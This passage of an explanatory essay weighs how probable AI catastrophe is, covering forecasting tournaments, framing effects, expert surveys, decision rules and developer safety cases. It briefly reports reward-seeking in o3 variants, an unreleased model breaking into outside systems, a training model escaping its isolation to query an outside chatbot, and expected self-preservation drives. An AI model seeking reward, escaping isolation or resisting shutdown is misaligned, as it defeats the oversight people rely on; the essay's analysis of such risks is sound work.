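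Even the positive result falls well short of step 3. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so they don't show how the released model would behave. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The second kind would be more worrying, because it would have no reason to keep seeking a grader's approval once the grader had lost power over it. Seeking a high score is also very different from seeking to overpower humanity, although Højmark and colleagues think an extreme reward-seeker might try to take control of the scoring.

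Testing the steps separately may miss how they affect one another. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as models become better at understanding their own situation. If so, good results from today's models would be a poor guide to the goals of more capable ones.

### How good are the forecasters?

Researchers can also test the people who make the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The superforecasters' low odds on AI winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal came from this tournament. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the institute's report, gives these median estimates for AI.

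| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

The institute's 2025 paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reviewed the questions whose answers were known by then. Both the AI experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The experts had given a gold-medal score by 2025 an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. The experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but it happened in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI systems went on to reach on several standard tests, though the experts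 did somewhat better. Across all the subjects in the tournament, however, neither group was clearly more accurate, and people who did well on the short-range questions didn't give noticeably higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

Forecasters still find AI progress hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR reported 27 hours in November, but it used a harder set of tasks, so that result isn't directly comparable with the forecast.

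Underestimating AI progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the danger by a similar amount. The short-range questions were mostly about what AI can do, and the probability of extinction also depends on goals, conflict and who would win. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving step 1 an 80% chance and the rest of the argument about 0.5%. Learning that step 1 is certain would raise the estimate only to 0.48%. It would rise further if faster progress also left less time to make systems safe, but that is a separate judgement, and the tournament's questions about test scores didn't measure anyone's skill at making it.

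Short-range questions are also a different kind of test. A forecaster can answer dozens of them and learn from the results, but can't do that with extinction. Survival would be almost useless for deciding which group was right. The gold medal was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' estimate as on the superforecasters'. But if AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, the two groups' estimates will have made that outcome almost equally likely:

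(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03

This would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1.

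## How does presentation change people's judgements?

Nobody can settle the dispute over AI catastrophe by waiting to see who was right, so most people judge it by what they read and hear. Imagining an event, hearing a detailed story about it or seeing a list of its causes can change how likely it seems, even without any new evidence.

### Imagined events and detailed stories

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 US presidential election, some of 97 students imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season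 game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Some students in each experiment also had to explain the imagined event, which made no further difference. Carroll interprets this to mean that people judge an event more likely when they find it easier to picture.

If imagining an event also makes people expect it more when the subject is AI, a speaker who asks an audience to suppose, purely as an exercise, that a hostile superintelligence exists may leave some of them expecting one. But Carter and Ford were both plausible winners, and imagining had no apparent effect on predictions of the team's record, which suggests that it doesn't influence every kind of prediction.

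Adding details to a story can't make it more probable, but can easily make it seem so. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed this in a 1983 paper. They asked 245 students, and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Most people at the congress were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. For each event, one group saw only the outcome, and another saw the same outcome with a possible cause.

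| Outcome | Added cause | Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

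Every outcome could also have happened without the added cause, so the numbers in the last column should be lower. But the forecasters who judged the invasion and the diplomatic break together gave them more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave the break alone.

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate. In another of their experiments, which supports this explanation, 58% of students said a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the equivalent mistake when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men.

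Psychologists still disagree about why this happens. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* lists several possible explanations, one of which is that people misread the question. The forecasters in Istanbul may have taken their question to mean "if Russia invades Poland, how likely is a break in relations?" They would then have been judging a conditional claim, when the researchers wanted a forecast. Readers of a story about AI can make the same mistake if they notice how naturally each event leads to the next and forget to ask how likely the first one is.

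Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate a probability. By this standard, a reader can reasonably conclude from a story like *AI 2027* that a catastrophe is possible, but should be suspicious if the story also makes one seem likely.

### Does a list of causes raise the estimate?

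The way an event is described usually changes how likely people think it is. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death due to an accident" covers the same cases as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but people tend to rate the longer version as more likely.

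For *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices plus appendicitis and two other diseases. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Those with the long list gave the three extra diseases and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these covered the same possibilities. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% with the short list to 16% with the long one.

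In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one outcome: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live between one and ten years, or live more than ten years. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When some medical students estimated the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and others estimated the chance that he would die there, the two averages added up to 99%. The excess appears when people compare one specific outcome with several unlisted alternatives, not whenever they are asked about an outcome.

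Listing more possibilities can affect decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did.

These experiments suggest that people may give "AI catastrophe" too low a probability when nobody lists how it could happen, and a higher one once they see engineered disease, war and economic takeover written down. This partly supports those who answer the question "But how?" with scenarios. However, the experiments mostly show that people's answers are inconsistent, not which answer is right. The longer list may have reminded the Stanford doctors of diseases they had overlooked. In Tel Aviv, by contrast, every group gave its outcome a higher probability than the medical literature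 supported. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities described in similar detail. For AI, this means listing the ways humanity could survive in as much detail as the ways it could be destroyed.

Listing the ways an outcome could happen doesn't always raise people's estimates of its probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples made no difference and listing untypical ones lowered the estimate. An advocate who illustrates the danger only with exotic inventions might therefore make it seem less likely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports that people who learn several routes to an outcome, with a probability for each, also judge the outcome less likely, at least partly because a few of them misunderstand the figures and give very low answers. Clearer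 explanations reduce the effect.

### Testing arguments on the public

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) briefly summarizes the main arguments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how Grace and Young tested them on about 570 members of the American public in four polls, the largest of which had 500 participants. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated the chance again.

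In the largest poll, 65% of people didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%. Some of these changes were probably accidental, since people who answered with a slider could easily fail to land on their earlier number.

One of the arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it came third from bottom at raising estimates, which is a reason not to trust people's own reports of how convincing they find an argument. The argument that experts are worried was the least effective. A reader of the results suggests that its example figure, a 5% chance of extinction, may have lowered the estimates of people who had started higher. Arguments about ordinary human activities getting out of hand raised estimates more than the "second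 species" argument did, so the most familiar comparison may not be the most persuasive. The poll was informal, though, and AI Impacts did no careful statistical analysis, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

Adding counterarguments made a much bigger difference. In the first poll, which had 40 participants, each argument appeared with objections listed underneath. 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, and those who lowered them often said they found the argument fairly compelling. Once Grace and Young removed the objections, more people raised their estimates than lowered them.

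The answer format also mattered. People gave lower estimates when they chose between buttons, two of which were for "less than 1%" and "1–5%", than when they used a slider or typed a number. The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger difference in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". Anyone who quotes public estimates of extinction risk should therefore also give the answer format.

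Small changes in a question's wording can change its meaning. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* explains this with a die. You know that one side has a star, and three other sides might have one. A reasonable answer to whether a star *will* come up is 1/6, because you know of only one star. A reasonable answer to whether a star *could* come up is 4/6. Two people who fully agree about the die, or about AI, can therefore give different numbers depending on how the question is worded.

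The Harvard audience described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also answered a question with an important qualification. It told them to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers were conditional estimates. Consider someone who puts the risk at 60% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and who thinks the two situations equally likely. Their forecast for the actual world is

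0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

but their answer to the survey would be 60%.

Soares gave a 13-minute talk at the event, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his arguments and raising objections. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 moved up. The effect was largest among people who had previously heard little about the subject, 60% of whom raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. People also became more confident in their answers.

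The event gave newcomers arguments they hadn't heard, so many of them may have had good reason to change their minds. But the study had no comparison group, the speaker helped write it, and people may have felt some pressure to agree after hearing him. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments rather than the occasion.

### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps these effects are small or uncertain because a talk or a paragraph is too short. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a much longer project in spring 2023. Eleven experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI spent eight weeks working with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions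 whose answers would change their minds.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% wasn't clearly due to the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention after GPT-4's release. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

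Much of the dispute was about dates and definitions. The project counted only extinction or an almost total collapse lasting a million years, so a world in which people lived comfortably but had lost all control to AI wouldn't have counted. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the population halving or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

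The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. This is a more general form of the worst-case analogy. The worried group were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future, but said they would change their minds if they saw real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities.

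One of the best questions the participants found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Such a small reduction is understandable, because if both sides had known of a single question that would settle most of their disagreement, they would probably have disagreed less already.

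The project shows that capable people can spend weeks on the same arguments, understand them and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100. It had only 22 participants, all recruited because they disagreed, so it can't show how most people would respond to a long debate.

### What separates the experts?

Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind such differences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, his 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. He found two clusters of experts, the first of which sees AI as a controllable tool. Experts in this group tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch off any system that misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the risk. The second group sees AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and expects advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

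The table gives average agreement with some of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
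| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ little about self-preservation. They differ far more about whether people could simply turn a system off, which concerns the outcome of a conflict rather than the system's goals. An argument that focuses on proving AI will resist shutdown may therefore not address what many of these experts doubt. The safety researchers' averages come from about ten people at most, so they are only a rough guide.

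Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its premises. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well (his abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it). But the correlation between knowing the concept and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

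Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. They included a passage by Russell, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk. None of the four readings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

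None of these studies presented the same argument to some people as an exercise and to others as a forecast. A simple experiment could do this by telling one group that the first three steps of the basic argument are assumptions, and telling the other that they will probably come true by 2040. Both groups would then estimate the chance that AI would win a conflict if one occurred, and the chance of catastrophe in the actual world. If the first group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose as much as the second's, readers would be treating assumptions as predictions.

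### Layers of argument

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) divides arguments on any big issue into layers. The first layer contains the objections people think of first, the second contains the usual replies, the third contains the replies to those, and so on. Gowers finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a first-layer objection without having looked up the answer. He admits that until recently he did much the same with AI.

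In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. Gowers suspects this was mainly because he had offered little beyond first-layer arguments. His main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. An obvious reply is that a chess program doesn't need human feelings to play for a win. That doesn't settle whether AI systems will have dangerous goals, but anyone who still relies on the objection has to answer the reply.

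Gowers also says he had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he might feel obliged to do if the arguments convinced him. When he finally read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he finished it within a day and thought it better than he had expected. He remains very uncertain and isn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular probability.

His account helps explain the AI Impacts poll. Estimates rose slightly on average when people saw a single layer of arguments, and mostly fell when a second layer of objections appeared underneath. One reader proposed adding a reply to each objection, but recognised that this might just reverse the result again. An editor can therefore influence what readers conclude by choosing where to stop, even if every sentence is accurate. An argument isn't correct just because it comes last, so readers who want to do better than the people in the poll have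 to compare the reasons at each layer.

### Should people reject the framing?

Ball thinks that arguing about the odds at all concedes too much. In his view, the real counterargument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and assumed that people who build AI must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blames years of stories in which brilliant men create machines that no one else can understand, and in which technical progress is as inevitable as a law of nature.

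He is right that framing can hide an assumption. Anyone who treats progress as inevitable in effect gives step 1 a probability of 100%, which excludes the possibility that people will decide not to build such systems. This assumption was explicit in the Harvard question but is often unstated in news reports. His claim that the AI industry imposed the story is less convincing, because he mentions earlier warnings from Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom was selling AI.

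Some experts decline to answer surveys whose framing they reject. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, and 2,778 took part. According to Scientific American, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey contains too few sceptics and its risk estimates are too high, but nobody knows how many did.

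### Distrusting an argument you can't fault

People sometimes refuse even to consider a hypothetical, which can look like cowardice or a failure to understand it. Alexander, who gives high odds of catastrophe, defends a refusal of this general kind in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. Someone who can't find the mistake in an argument may still have good reason to distrust it, because they might not be able to find the mistake in a bad argument either.

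Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance and then hears an argument for it. The reader fails to find a fault in 90% of sound arguments, but also in 60% of unsound ones, because clever people have polished them. Failing to find a fault is therefore only 1.5 times as likely if the argument is sound. If we assume for simplicity that the claim is true exactly when the argument is sound, the reader's estimate should rise from 10% to about 14%. An expert who misses the fault in only 5% of unsound arguments should go from 10% to 67%. The two are right to react differently to the same argument, even though neither can answer it.

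The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration behaved somewhat like the first reader. They understood the worried group's reasoning but gave it little weight without demonstrations. This is reasonable in a field where long chains of argument have rarely been tested. It also offers some protection against the effect Carroll found, because a person who won't imagine the catastrophe in detail can't be swayed by picturing it.

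But someone who applies this policy to every subject could never learn anything surprising from an argument. The policy also has to apply to reassuring arguments, such as a clever proof that no machine could ever outwit us. And people who follow it stay close to the credence they started with, which is little help if that credence came from films, friends or the first article they read.

This kind of distrust is easier to justify toward a forecast than toward an exercise, because accepting an exercise doesn't commit anyone to a probability. Someone who refuses to consider the exercise may never learn what evidence to look for.

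## How probable must a catastrophe be to justify action?

A catastrophe can be quite improbable and still justify action if the precaution works and takes little money or effort. People who smell gas call an engineer without first deciding that an explosion is likely. Similarly, a reader who thinks the argument for AI catastrophe is probably wrong may still have good reason to want precautions.

### The decision rule

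A simple rule is to act when

reduction in probability × loss > cost

with the loss and the cost in the same units. Gowers gives an example. Tsimerman, who co-wrote the taxonomy of extinction scenarios, asked him to help advise a new institute where mathematicians would work on AI safety. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, this would surely be worth doing, because it would save over eight million lives in expectation:

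0.001 × 8.2 billion people = 8.2 million

The 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value, to 9.99%, would save only 820,000 lives.

How much to spend on a measure depends on how much it reduces the risk. The size of the risk only sets a limit, since no measure can remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% has reason to spend a great deal to halve it, but even someone who puts it at 30% shouldn't pay for a measure that doesn't lower it.

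The more lives a measure would sacrifice, therefore, the more support it needs. Suppose that a testing programme costs $1 billion, which could have saved 200,000 lives if spent on basic health care. Suppose also that a ten-year halt to AI development would delay medical advances that would have saved 50 million people. These figures are invented to show how the rule works.

| Measure | Cost in lives | Smallest cut in extinction risk that justifies it |
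|---|---|---|
| Testing programme | 200,000 | 0.0024 percentage points (1 in 41,000) |
| Ten-year halt | 50 million | 0.61 percentage points (1 in 164) |

On these figures, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who put the risk at 0.38%, could easily support the testing but not the halt, even if the halt removed the whole risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could support the halt if it removed about a sixteenth of that risk. The two could agree to fund the tests while disagreeing about the halt.

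*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. It models a benevolent planner who must decide whether to accept AI that would make everyone much richer but might kill them. If extinction could happen only at the moment AI takes over, the planner would accept a risk of up to 0.28%. The paper also finds that the planner would give up at least 10% of world consumption every year to avoid the danger, even with the model's risk probabilities set at 1%.

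The paper concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But it gets the 10% by comparing a risky future with one in which the spending guarantees a good outcome, so the figure is a price for complete safety, which nobody offers. Whether the next billion dollars of research is worth funding depends on how much risk it would remove.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks public debate often ignores the size of the loss. The title of his *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) summarizes the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed such talk as fearmongering.

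Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than wasting a test. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price argues that wrongly dismissing AI risk would be far worse than wrongly warning of it, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want to dismiss it.

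His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster seals, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. The night before the launch they argued for a delay, and their managers at first agreed. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

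For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk from technology that could destroy the species. Even at that level, the expected loss is 820 lives. But he doesn't say what in AI would correspond to one flight. It could be one training run, one year of development or the whole future of AI. The choice matters because a thousand risks of 1 in 10 million add up to about 1 in 10,000.

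The *Challenger* case supports a low bar for delaying a launch, which is a minor precaution. If the engineers had wanted to ground the shuttle for ten years, the question about April would have been more reasonable. Price's principle also concerns what people should do, not what they should believe. A government can require safety tests without thinking that catastrophe is likely, just as a jury can acquit for lack of proof without thinking that the defendant is innocent.

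### "We can't know, so it will be fine"

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander argues that it is a mistake to infer "it'll be fine" from "we have literally no idea how it could go". He is criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that extinction by AI, like every other imaginable future, is a distant possibility, and that we should "take the plunge".

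Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but people would still see reason to worry. He uses this example to answer three versions of Cowen's argument.

One version of the argument is that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so we should assume that AI won't. But AI has no agreed reference class, just as there is no record of previous starships. Alexander contrasts a hundred major inventions that humanity survived with about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. Another version is that death is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is about 1%. This assumes that all hundred are equally likely, and anyone could halve the answer by thinking of another hundred outcomes. The last version is that we should assume there is no danger until somebody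 proves there is. Alexander says that doctors reasoned like this early in the coronavirus pandemic, when nobody had yet studied whether the virus could spread between people.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make anyone safe, but it doesn't make catastrophe likely either. Cowen also has a better argument, missing from Alexander's three versions. He says it is easier to describe how a society collapses than how it holds together, so people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about the distant future. Carroll's finding that imagining an event can make people expect it gives some support to this claim of bias. Such a bias is a reason to lower an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but not to stop estimating it.

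### When a big enough loss justifies anything

The decision rule has an embarrassing consequence. Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and threatens, if you refuse, to use secret powers to kill a billion billion people. You are almost certain that this is nonsense and give it a chance of one in a thousand trillion. The expected loss is still

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 1,000 lives

so under the rule you should pay. If you lower the probability, the stranger can name a bigger number. This is Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They based it on Pascal's argument that people should act as if God exists because they could gain heaven and have little to lose.

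Serious work on existential risk can produce numbers like the stranger's. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes Bostrom's estimate that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this is right. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

which is more than enough to justify closing every hospital on Earth to pay for it. *Exceeding Expectations* proposes a less demanding test called stochastic dominance. You reject an option only if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some level. Someone who refuses the stranger passes, because refusing gives a better chance of keeping the $10.

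Price accepts that the mugging is a reasonable objection to his principle but says it isn't relevant to AI, where people give probabilities that are far from tiny. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, likewise denies making an argument like Pascal's, since he puts the risk over the next century at around 10%. This is a good answer if such estimates are roughly right, but many people doubt them.

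It is also incomplete, because the rule uses the reduction in risk, which can be tiny even when the risk is large. Gowers counts only people alive today, so he avoids Bostrom's enormous numbers, but his figure of eight million lives assumes that the mathematicians would lower the risk. If they had a 50.5% chance of lowering it by 0.1 percentage points and a 49.5% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by discovering something that helps companies build more capable systems, the institute would save 82,000 lives in expectation. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would cause 82,000 deaths in expectation. Nobody can estimate the effects of research that finely, so a large expected benefit is convincing only if there is a specific reason to think the work will help more than it harms. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release meets this condition more easily than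 most measures, because the developer can act on the results.

### Precautions can be dangerous too

The mild form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify delaying measures against it. The strong form holds that nobody may do something risky until they have proved it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids everything, including precautions, because precautions carry risks too. For example, keeping a new medicine off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves some of them to die of the disease.

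Sunstein also describes "probability neglect", in which people react to how terrible an outcome is and almost ignore how likely it is. In one experiment he discusses, the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Neglecting probability can lead to deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads as a result. Sunstein still accepts some planning around the worst case when nobody can estimate the probabilities and the precaution isn't too expensive.

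The neglected danger may also come from AI. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that other risks from AI are as important as extinction and much more urgent. They expect people to do great harm with AI long before any system could do it alone, and they warn that rules proposed by industry leaders would strengthen those leaders' own power. They themselves invoke the precautionary principle. Part of their case was that runaway AI needed a major scientific advance and was probably a long way off. That claim is harder to defend after the progress of 2026, but their warning about power doesn't depend on how soon runaway AI arrives.

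These objections are strongest against a long halt. Suppose that a halt everyone joined would cut the risk by three percentage points. If only the most careful companies joined, less careful ones would take the lead, and the risk would rise by one point. With a 25% chance that everyone joins, the expected reduction is

0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0

The halt would then achieve nothing on average. At a 50% chance it would cut the risk by one percentage point, enough to pass the test in the table. So the case for a halt depends heavily on whether governments could enforce it, and we can't answer that question with arguments about superintelligence. A halt does have the advantage that people can end it if it turns out to be a mistake, whereas extinction is permanent.

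Some measures fall in between. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had got into outside computer systems during an internal test. The pause was expensive for the company, but it was a response to a known fault and much easier to justify than stopping all AI development for ten years.

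### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is thin, the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. Developers will usually go ahead if critics have to prove that a system is dangerous, but will usually have to wait if they themselves have to prove that it is safe.

Some industries require developers to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

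OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes OpenAI's three stages: research, use by staff and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. During research, the company depends mainly on isolating and monitoring its models because it says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

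An incident on 20 September is an example of the kind of evidence such a review might consider. A model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. It is partly reassuring that one safeguard caught the failure of another. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though this helps only if someone notices the problem and gives the order.

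No developer could meet Price's aviation standard by testing alone. To be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10 million per trial, you need about 30 million independent trials without a disaster, because

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^30,000,000 ≈ 5%

Airlines make that many flights in about ten months. An AI developer can run millions of tests too, but none of them gives a system a real opportunity to take control of the world. A safety case for such a system has to rely on an argument that good behaviour in the tests will continue outside them.

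Who judges the argument also matters. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. At Thiokol, too, managers could overrule the people who understood the danger. OpenAI has taken some steps towards outside judgement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company to check its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety rules and backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors.

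On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, since the proposal would make developers prove their safeguards work, but the proof will mean little if the company seeking permission also decides what counts as sufficient.
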